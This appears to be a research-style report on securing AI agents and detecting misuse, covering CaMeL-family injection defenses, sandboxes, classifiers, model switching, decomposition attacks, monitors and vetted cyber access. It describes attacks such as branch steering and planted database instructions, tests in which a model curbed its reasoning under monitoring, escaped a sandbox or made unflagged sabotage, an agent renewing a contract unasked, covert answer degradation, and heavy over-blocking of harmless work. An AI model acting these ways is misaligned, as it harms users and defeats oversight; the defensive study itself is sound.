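An agent can also switch between configurations during a task. It might read the payment provider's website first, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems. The switch has to be one-way because anything hostile on the website is still in the agent's context. Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because the context window is empty. But poisoned memories can carry over, so the harness would have to treat the agent's saved notes as untrusted input too.

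Meta doesn't present the rule as complete protection. The rule doesn't cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers. A draft fix with a hidden flaw would satisfy the rule but still do harm if the engineer accepted it.

### Sandboxes, credentials and links

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies' security staff, describes a case much like the billing agent's. A developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent finds instructions in the code repository to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes. The agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the product, and network limits contain anything it tries to send. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach customers.

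A sandbox restricts the files, processes and network connections that the agent's commands can reach. Companies have to set one up deliberately, because a harness doesn't necessarily provide isolation. They also have to consider the agent's tools together. If the agent can run any command and connect to any address, blocking its email tool does little to prevent leaks, because the agent can upload a file instead. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar problem that the security company PromptArmor demonstrated in Google's Antigravity coding tool. A poisoned guide on the web led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out by directing a browser subagent to a malicious site.

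Even a well-configured sandbox can't evaluate the content of the traffic it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can make it send sensitive data in a plausible message.

OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work only for a particular task and service. The billing agent's credential might let it read the invoice repository until morning and do nothing else. A separate service can store longer-lived passwords and keep them out of the model's context window, so that an injection can't get the model to repeat them. If something goes wrong, the company has to stop the agent and separately cancel its credentials, because a token that the agent passed to another service may keep working after the agent stops, and canceling a credential doesn't halt work already underway.

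OpenAI built a safeguard called Safe Url that tries to detect when a link opened by ChatGPT would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link and tells the agent to find another way. The same check covers navigation in the Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent. Because Safe Url checks the outgoing information, it doesn't need to recognize the injection. OpenAI says that the model's training stops most of the attacks the company knows of before this check matters, but it gives no figure for how many of the rest Safe Url catches.

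The Atlas agent also asks users to confirm consequential actions such as purchases and emails. OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when the task doesn't require an account, and to avoid broad requests such as to review their email and do whatever is needed. Refusing to confirm an action blocks only that action. If the engineer refuses to let the billing agent send an email, the agent has still read the customer records and might disclose them another way.

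### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents a stranger's text from adding actions to the agent's plan. Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, which divides the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its three parts:

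- A planning model sees the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see the untrusted data that the tools return.
- A quarantined model reads untrusted data and extracts what the plan asks for, such as a name or a date. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

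Suppose the engineer asks the agent to email the refund list to Bob, whose address is in a support channel that customers can also write in. Adapting an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the planning model might write:

```
messages = read_channel("support")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", messages)
refunds  = read_file("refunds.csv")
send_email(address, refunds)
```

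If nobody has tampered with the channel, the interpreter fetches the messages and tags them as coming from that channel. The quarantined model finds Bob's address, which inherits the tag. The refund list is tagged as readable only by the finance team. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks whether the recipient is on that team. Bob is, so the interpreter sends the email.

Suppose a stranger has posted a message in the channel telling any AI system to send the company's access keys to an outside address. An ordinary agent would read the message with the same model that chooses its next action. In CaMeL, the planning model never receives the message, and the plan contains no step that opens the keys. The quarantined model reads the message and may try to follow it, but it can only return a value for "address".

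The stranger can still attack that value. Suppose the message gives the stranger's own address as Bob's new one. The steps of the plan stay the same, but the last one would now send the refund list to the stranger. CaMeL also tracks data because splitting the work between two models doesn't prevent this. The policy denies the call because the stranger's address isn't allowed to receive the list.

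Researchers call the first kind of attack a control-flow attack, because the attacker tries to change which actions the agent takes, and the second a data-flow attack. Policies against data-flow attacks can easily be too strict. A rule that no recipient's address may come from untrusted text would stop the thief but also block the legitimate email to Bob.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

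Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, measured this trade-off by rerunning CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo, three times each with two models. With policies on, CaMeL blocked the attack in all of the nearly 600 attacked runs that finished, but it completed only 37.5% of the tasks with either model when there was no attack. With policies off, it completed 67% with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5, but five of 622 attacks succeeded.

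The policies therefore reduced the completed work by almost half, though 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. This test may also understate their value. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task would never call, so fixing the plan in advance was usually enough to stop the attack. An attacker who could guess the plan would concentrate on the remaining third.

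Splitting the agent in two makes it complete fewer tasks, even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to others. Running each agent under CaMeL without policies reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points, so better planning seems to reduce it. The researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the planning model writes code to process results it never sees.

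Garby and colleagues built a successor called Randori that can complete many of the tasks that policies would otherwise block. Before the agent reads anything from outside, Randori's planning model can make an exception that allows a particular piece of untrusted data to be used for a sensitive action. An injection therefore can't influence that decision. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Without these exceptions, no attack succeeded in the tests on two of the models, but Randori completed fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus, for example, it completed 62.5% instead of 75%.

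The researchers also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a plan assumes that a customer is rich, changes the assumption if the balance is low, and emails an outsider if the assumption still stands. When the balance is high, the plan never changes the assumption. CaMeL tags a variable only when the plan changes it, so it treats the assumption as public, and the email reveals that the customer is rich. A stranger can't directly make the planning model write such a plan, but the example shows that careful tracking can miss a leak.

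Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof against leaks of this kind. It proves a form of noninterference, which means that if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, the probabilities of what an outsider observes must be the same, apart from whether the program finishes. The proof covers only what the tags record, so it can't show that a developer labeled the data correctly or made sensible exceptions.

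### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

CaMeL requires a plan before the agent reads the reports or the code. But when the engineer goes home, nobody knows which module contains the billing fault. The agent has to read the reports to decide which code to open, and what it finds in that code determines what it should do next.

A plan can include branches for situations that might arise. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, took this approach for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planning model has no access to the screen, so it writes the branches in advance, and the quarantined model identifies which situation has occurred. These plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. About half of each plan dealt with situations that didn't arise in a given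 run.

Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on the first attempt and up to 57% within five attempts. The 57% figure applies only if someone can pick out the successful attempt, which is harder when each attempt changes real files. They also tried Fides, a related Microsoft design that plans one step at a time while hiding the tools' output from the planner. Fides did about as well, but their version of CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while Fides used 29.6 times as many, which few companies would pay for in an overnight run.

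More branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. In branch steering, the attacker deceives the quarantined model about what is on the screen, so that the agent takes a permitted branch that serves the attacker. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice. Many plans already include a step for dismissing such notices, and the agent's click led to an attacker's website. Neither checking the page's underlying code nor asking a second model reliably stopped such attacks. CaMeL's policies are little help here, because the same click can dismiss a notice or delete a file, depending on what is under the pointer.

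A planner may even undo the protection to finish its task. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task to read a file and follow its instructions. The planning model wrote a loop that matched each instruction in the file to a tool. With policies off, whoever wrote the file could then choose the agent's actions. The overnight repair could lead a planner to take the same shortcut, because a bug report is largely a list of steps to follow.

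Long tasks often involve several agents, and protecting each one separately doesn't protect the group. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran three agents under CaMeL and asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinator got the records from a database agent, but someone had planted an instruction in the database. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the attacker.

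The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately, and its interpreter blocks anything from a tool from entering an instruction. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL reduced completed work on the 112 professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The security result means little for the strongest models because the attacks came from a fixed list, and GPT-5.5 had resisted all of them without CaMeL.

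Some problems with a long plan are visible before it starts. CaMeLoT, the successor that Nikolaou and colleagues developed, converts the plan into a model of every path it could take and checks each path against rules such as

Always(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

This rule forbids the agent from sending money when the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. CaMeL would detect a violation only on reaching the payment, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT detects it before any tool runs and sends the path that broke the rule to the planning model, which can then write a better plan. To keep the check manageable, CaMeLoT allows for more paths through a loop than could really occur, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

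### Broad permissions and tired approvers

Narrow permissions are easy to choose for a task with a known end, but the billing agent may start with the invoice module and then find that it needs the payment provider's test system, a database log and another team's code. The engineer could grant all of this at the start, but that would give an attacker more to exploit through an injection. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends that the agent pause and ask when a task outgrows its original permissions, which at three in the morning would stop the repair until someone responds.

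Permissions can also expand without anyone asking. An update may let a connector change tickets when it could previously only read them. OpenAI advises companies to keep new abilities switched off until someone has reviewed them.

Approvals depend on a person paying attention. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it, and that approval can be disruptive or ineffective for agents working in the background. An engineer who arrives to find 60 requests waiting may be tempted to approve them without checking each one. OpenAI suggests showing reviewers what an action would change and where any data would go, and choosing thresholds that let routine work continue. It also says in its guide that a model's review should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

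Products are nevertheless moving toward automatic approval. Anthropic made Claude Code's auto mode the default on three of its subscription plans in 2026, according to Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. This avoids relying on tired people to approve actions, but the protection then depends on a classifier's judgment.

### Harm through permitted actions

Some harmful actions stay within every limit. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company allows payments to that vendor and the amount is under the limit, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract. This example involves no attack, but an attacker could use an injection to request the same renewal.

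Randori's two failures were also of this kind. The user had told the agent to read a file and pay whoever it named, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked. Randori blocked this attack when the researchers turned off its exceptions, but then it couldn't pay legitimate bills from a file either. Debenedetti and colleagues had found the same weakness in CaMeL and excluded it from the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop. Garby and colleagues argue that information-flow defenses in general have this limit, because the tags record where a value came from and not whether it is true.

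The billing agent would face this problem as soon as the company let it issue refunds. A stranger could report a double charge that never happened, in the same form that honest customers use. A policy that lets the agent act on honest reports will also allow this one unless something checks the claim against the payment records. A cap limits the loss from each false report, but a stranger could still file a hundred of them and collect a small refund for each.

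## How is misuse detected and stopped while the model is working?

Sandboxes and narrow permissions protect a company from its own agent, but they don't restrain someone who misuses an agent on their own computer, where they decide what it can access. That person still has to send every request to a service where the model's developer can check both the request and the reply. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers in case the model fails to refuse, and review accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers. In the developers' own tests, these safeguards stop most open attempts at misuse. They are weaker against a harmful task divided into innocent-looking pieces, and they also interrupt legitimate work.

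### One request through Astra's safeguards

Suppose the thief has an ordinary account and asks Astra to find an unknown flaw in the billing company's payment server and write an exploit for it. Astra should refuse. OpenAI trains it partly in simulated agent tasks based on real cyber-related use. In these tasks, Astra has to avoid harmful actions as well as harmful answers, because an agent could break into the server and still refuse in its written reply.

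OpenAI measured refusals on a fixed set of jailbreaks for cyber requests. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores measure the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so they don't show how often a jailbreak would succeed against the whole system. They probably also overstate Astra's lead, because attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts to beat earlier GPT models.

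But memorization can't explain most of the improvement. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Even if Astra refused every prompt from the familiar attackers, it must have refused at least 83% of the new attacker's prompts to reach 91.5% overall.

Stricter training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests, up from 94.3% for Sol, but it also refused 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%.

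Suppose the thief finds a jailbreak that works, and Astra starts writing the exploit. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs a classifier on Astra's internal activations as the model generates text. If the classifier detects signs that harmful content may be coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the reply or resumes sending it. OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

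Every conversation also goes through a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a second model called a safety reasoner identifies the reply's threat category, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. It also blocks some work that the monitored model's training would allow, such as large-scale vulnerability research by users OpenAI hasn't vetted.

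Someone whose attempt at misuse fails will probably try again. When an account crosses a set risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review, and sometimes human review. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together can count against a user even if each attempt falls in the dual-use gray area. The company can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

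OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary for accounts it considers risky. Under this boundary, the model refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. Astra might therefore refuse to answer a question about server software that it would have answered for the thief the day before.

Account enforcement is harder when the account belongs to a business with thousands of customers. If one customer misuses the model, banning the account would punish all the rest. OpenAI lets such businesses attach an identifier for the end user to each request, so that it can act against that person alone. OpenAI still calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", because the same activity can come from an attacker or a defender.

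The failure rates of these layers can be multiplied only if a jailbreak that gets past the model is no more likely than any other to get past the classifiers. In that case, if the model refuses 91.5% of jailbreaks and the classifiers catch 90%, only 0.85% should get through. But a request worded to look like routine maintenance may fool both. In the worst case, the classifiers would miss every jailbreak that the model missed, and 8.5% would get through. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to share weaknesses.

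### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic's Fable 5 often handles a suspicious request by switching to another model. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, but has additional classifiers. For cyber misuse, a probe reads the model's activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier. If the combined results indicate misuse, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the request instead, and the app shows the user which model replied.

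Anthropic's tests show that a thief switched from Mythos 5 to Opus 4.8 would lose most of the ability to write browser exploits but little of the ability to reproduce known vulnerabilities. In one test, models had to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials, while Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%. The gap was much smaller on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description. Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% on the first attempt and Opus 4.8 reproduced 78.1%.

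Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no advantage over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That conclusion depends on the classifiers detecting the task. They did so in 407 of 410 runs of ExploitBench, the test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but took 27 turns on average. In that time, an attacker could get useful analysis from Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 could then build on. An attacker would also disguise the task's purpose, which the benchmark does not do.

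The method builds on earlier research at Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described classifiers trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test, the classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

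Its 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, introduced the use of a lightweight probe to check all traffic and a stronger classifier to check suspicious cases. The system also judges each reply in the context of the conversation, since a reply can look harmless by itself. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one-fortieth of the computing power of a version that ran the stronger classifier on everything.

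To train Fable 5's cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of forbidden exchanges and added variations that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most. It then kept adding attacks from its automated red-teamers. Anthropic emphasized long agent tasks in the training data because it expects those to enable the most widespread abuse.

Fable 5 interrupts far more work than that 0.05% suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. The company made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. According to Fortune (2026), early data showed that up to 5% of sessions switched to Opus, but the figure doesn't show how many of those users meant harm.

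Giving an innocent user a good answer from a weaker model harms them less than refusing, which makes the large safety margin easier to accept. Anthropic has since used the same approach for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But the switch can seriously disrupt an agent working overnight. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. Exploit code in a customer's bug report could therefore switch the billing agent to an older model in the middle of a difficult repair.

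The rest of the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the classifiers again, because the text that triggered them is still there. On Anthropic's API, the request fails unless the customer has set up a fallback. A stranger could presumably exploit this to disrupt an agent, even one that ignores every injected instruction.

Users also need to know when a switch has happened. At launch, Fable 5 had a separate safeguard that weakened its answers, without telling the user, to avoid helping rival developers build advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash within hours from researchers and developers, who felt they could no longer trust the model's answers. Two days after the release, Anthropic's revised system card described a visible switch to Opus instead.

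Switching between models caused problems for outside evaluators even when it was visible. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and others were routed to Opus 4.8. A benchmark score for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect Opus 4.8's answers.

### Misuse split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can avoid many of these checks by never making an openly harmful request. The GTG-1002 group did this by dividing its attack into small technical jobs for separate Claude agents. To recognize such an attack, a monitor has to analyze enough of the jobs together.

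In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) split harmful goals into innocent-looking subtasks, including tasks for agents. This worked on GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. They then added a second, inexpensive model that reviewed each new subtask together with all the earlier ones and judged whether they were adding up to something harmful.

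With a carefully written prompt, the monitor defended successfully in 93% of cases. It also remained effective when the attacker mixed in unrelated tasks to hide the pattern. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how often newer models would comply. The monitor result is more relevant today, but it depends on the whole sequence of subtasks passing through one place, which doesn't happen if an attacker spreads them over several conversations or accounts.

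For Astra, OpenAI made its safeguards better at using context from more than one conversation, and it expanded what its monitors can see for high-risk users. If the thief asks about a server's software on Monday and about a crash in the same software on Tuesday, the monitor can consider the questions together. But the account must first look risky, so a careful thief who opens a new account for each question might avoid this monitoring.

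Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar or greater capability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' services. SecurityBrief Asia reports that the purpose is to detect new jailbreaks and misuse spread over several requests, and to reduce false positives. Anthropic promised not to train new models on this data. An investigator who discovers a harmful plan can go back through the records and see which earlier requests were part of it. A company that discovers a new jailbreak can also check who has already used it.

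Retention has drawbacks for honest users. Some evaluators refused to run their private test questions on Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep a copy. The consultancy Forrester warned companies in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* that safety monitoring and potential government visibility had become "adjacent concepts". A bank or hospital might reasonably prefer a weaker model to one whose developer stores customer or patient records for a month.

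Thirty days may also be too short for a patient attacker, and even permanent records would cover only one developer's models. If the thief researches the server with Claude, writes the exploit with GPT-6 Astra and tests it with a model he has downloaded, no single company can see the whole campaign. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to share information about suspicious users to connect the first two steps, and neither would have a record of the third.

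### A second net for hijacked agents

A hijacked billing agent might not set off the misuse classifiers, because uploading a file to an outside address is an ordinary action and the engineer has asked for nothing harmful. Astra has another monitor that may help, because it looks for agents acting outside the user's instructions. OpenAI based it on its internal monitor for unauthorized actions, which can cause the same leaks and destructive changes as an injection.

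The monitor therefore provides a second chance to catch an injection that has got past the model's training. It does much less against the thief, because an agent that breaks into a server for him is following his instructions.

The monitor reads the agent's reasoning together with its actions and the conversation's inputs and outputs. Reading the reasoning alone isn't enough. In one test, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target and told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Astra then wrote much less reasoning, and a monitor that read only the reasoning missed some of the attacks. A monitor that also saw the actions detected all of them.

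In another test, closer to an injection, OpenAI gave Astra 40 ordinary coding tasks along with an instruction, hidden from the monitors, to escape its sandbox and disable a monitoring process. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning missed some escapes, but one that saw everything except that instruction caught them all. In a real injection, the monitor would probably see the planted text too, which should make detection easier.

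However, a malicious change to an invoice program may be less conspicuous than a sandbox escape. In a code-sabotage test, Astra sometimes made a harmful change that even the monitor with full access didn't rate as suspicious enough to flag. A skilled attacker would use prompt injection to cause that kind of change.

The monitor can also act too late, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold actions while it checks them. When it detects a severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation, but OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur first. For example, an agent can send out access keys in a single tool call, and pausing it a few seconds later doesn't bring them back. The monitor is more useful when an attack takes many steps, such as searching a mailbox for customer records and then uploading them one batch at a time.

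What happens after a pause depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, users may be able to read an explanation, review what the agent did and let it continue with the monitor still on. Tasks that run through OpenAI's programming interface stop, and some cannot resume. If the billing agent paused at two in the morning, most of the night's work might be unfinished when the engineer arrived. OpenAI can send automatic alerts to a business customer's security team, so a company with staff on duty could respond sooner.

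Coverage also depends on how a company has connected its software to the model. Some requests are stateless, meaning they carry no lasting identifier to link one to the next. OpenAI's monitor can check each of these requests and send an alert, but it can't join them into a trajectory or pause the conversation automatically. The billing agent might read a customer file in one request and upload a file in another, and the monitor couldn't link both actions to the same agent. OpenAI doesn't apply the monitor to Astra on an older interface called Chat Completions, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time.

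### Why most flags can be false

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag legitimate tasks if misuse is rare. Suppose a developer's customers run one million agent tasks, and 100 of them are malicious. The monitor catches 95% of the malicious tasks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. It therefore flags 95 malicious tasks and about 5,000 legitimate ones, so only about 2% of its flags are correct.

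More generally, let b be the share of tasks that are malicious, c the share of malicious tasks that the monitor catches, and f the share of legitimate tasks that it flags. The share of flags that are true is

bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

When malicious tasks are rare (b is tiny), catching more of them (raising c) barely increases the share of flags that are true. Even if the monitor caught all 100 malicious tasks, only about 2% of its flags would be true. For half its flags to be true while it still caught 95% of the malicious tasks, the monitor could flag at most about one legitimate task in 10,500.

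This is another good reason to check suspicious cases twice, besides saving computing power. Suppose a second check confirms 95% of the true flags and clears 99% of the false ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 90 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones remain flagged, so 64% of the flags are now true, but the number of missed attacks rises from five to about ten.

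Knowing something about the user helps in the same way. If one in 100 tasks from accounts already under suspicion were malicious, about 66% of the original monitor's flags on those tasks would be correct without a second check. OpenAI can therefore justify limits on those accounts that would be unreasonable to impose on everyone.

A single flag is also a poor reason to ban someone. If each task in the example came from a different customer, banning every flagged account would remove 95 attackers and about 5,000 legitimate customers. Pausing a task or switching to a weaker model does less damage when the monitor is wrong.

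In its internal monitoring, OpenAI rates misbehavior by its own agents on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 4 means that an action seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from flags raised in tests designed to trigger them, every level-4 flag so far has been a false alarm. The alarm can still be useful because a real case could be very serious, but someone has to keep investigating the flags.

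Both companies have been open with customers about false positives. Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. When a classifier stops a request before the model has produced any output, Anthropic charges for it only if the reason was related to biology, copying the model's abilities, or advanced AI development, because it says false positives are lowest in those areas. It doesn't charge when its cyber classifiers stop a request at that stage, which suggests that they are wrong more often.

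Fixing a gap in a model's safeguards can cause more false alarms. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, such as when an engineer asks an agent to repair billing code.

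## Who may use a model's strongest cyber capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their models' strongest cyber capabilities for users they have vetted, because a request often doesn't show whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Suppose the billing company's engineer and the thief each ask a model to find flaws in the same payment software. The model would do the same work for both, but the engineer would fix the flaws and the thief would use them to break in. If the AI developer refuses both requests, the flaws remain until someone else finds them, but if it helps both, the thief may break in before the engineer can fix them.

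### Anthropic's four categories

To decide what Fable 5 should help with, Anthropic weighs how much a request offers attackers against how much it offers defenders. It sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; tampering with logs to hide a break-in | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; moving from one hacked machine to others | Block for now |
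| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that anyone can reach; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw; responding to an attack | Allow |

Some prohibited techniques have legitimate uses. A security team might disguise a test program to find out whether the company's antivirus software detects it. Anthropic prohibits such work on Fable 5 anyway, because the techniques can do great harm and are common in real attacks.

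High-risk dual use is the everyday work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. According to Anthropic, the legitimacy of this work depends on who does it and who authorized it. A prompt can't prove either one. The GTG-1002 spies claimed to work for security firms, just as an honest tester would. Anthropic therefore expects to block this category on Fable 5 until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

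The classifiers can't always identify a request's category. If the engineer asks why an input crashes the invoice program, the question could be ordinary debugging or the first step toward an exploit. Anthropic therefore sets the classifiers to block anything that doesn't look clearly safe. This also blocks requests that are probably harmless, a safety margin that includes much of the low-risk category and some benign work.

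### Why finding flaws depends on what other models can do

Anthropic classifies finding a vulnerability as low-risk if other widely available models could find it, and as high-risk if they would probably miss it.

The distinction comes from measuring how much a model helps an attacker beyond what the other models he could use would provide. If the thief could find the flaw with another model, Fable 5's refusal would barely slow him down, and the engineer would lose a chance to fix the flaw first. Anthropic blocks the automatic writing of exploits more broadly, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a published report or a patch.

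Anthropic illustrates the principle with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have given attackers a great advantage. That ability no longer helps them, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The boundary therefore moves as other models improve. Downloadable models have been catching up: AISI measured a lag of six to ten months on hacking tasks in 2025 and a shorter one in its July 2026 report. AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the more recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

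The rule is also difficult to apply, because a request to check the invoice module doesn't show how hard its flaws are to find. And it denies defenders Fable 5's help with the flaws they would struggle to find without it. Anthropic and OpenAI try to address this by giving vetted defenders more access.

### Two ways to divide access

Anthropic divides access by offering one model as both the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. It had provided an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work through the Project Glasswing program. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* describes Glasswing as a competitor to OpenAI's program.

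OpenAI's program, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, offers OpenAI's general-purpose models with looser cyber safeguards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, Blue removed the system that screens cyber requests, but the model itself could still refuse. Daybreak Red offers separate models that OpenAI has trained to be better at some cyber tasks and to refuse less often. Blue resembles Anthropic's split because both loosen the checks around a model without changing the model itself.

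Alex Goller, an architect at the security company Illumio, called OpenAI's two access tiers "a good first step" in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*.

OpenAI was more cautious with Astra. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reports that at first only a small group of "alpha testers" would have full access to its cyber capabilities. The group included the US government and some companies already in the trusted access program. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that the safeguards were well calibrated.

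### What Daybreak Blue unlocks

OpenAI tested how often Astra completed security tasks with and without Daybreak Blue. Some tasks required a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of these without Daybreak Blue and 92% with it. On red-teaming tasks, in which the model attacks a system to test its defenses, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task that involved finding, analyzing or patching flaws.

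Proofs of concept matter to defenders because a scan can report more possible flaws than a company has time to fix. If the billing company's scan reports 200, proofs of concept can show the engineer which ones an attacker could use.

Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of the requests in another test. OpenAI's August post shows that these are mostly advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits or getting past a login, although the system card calls them arbitrary cyber requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the first Red model of that generation, completed 95.0% of the requests, compared with 2.0% for Sol with Daybreak Blue.

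In one example, the user asks for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and reads the browser's cookies, which an intruder can use to get into someone's accounts. Of the models and settings that OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. On Fable 5, such a program would probably count as credential theft or malware, both of which Anthropic's classifiers are meant to block.

These figures measure how often a model does what the user asks, and they don't cover users who try to jailbreak it. They show how much a user's access depends on vetting. An ordinary user who asks Astra for a proof of concept almost never gets one, while a user with Daybreak Blue almost always does. Someone who stole a Blue account would gain a lot but would still need Red for most of the advanced work.

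### GPT-6 Cyber and what vetted users have found

In November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find flaws, test whether attackers could exploit them, and help fix them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), selected customers in the Red tier received it first, and OpenAI plans to offer it to the rest of the tier. The model solved 48.5% of the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

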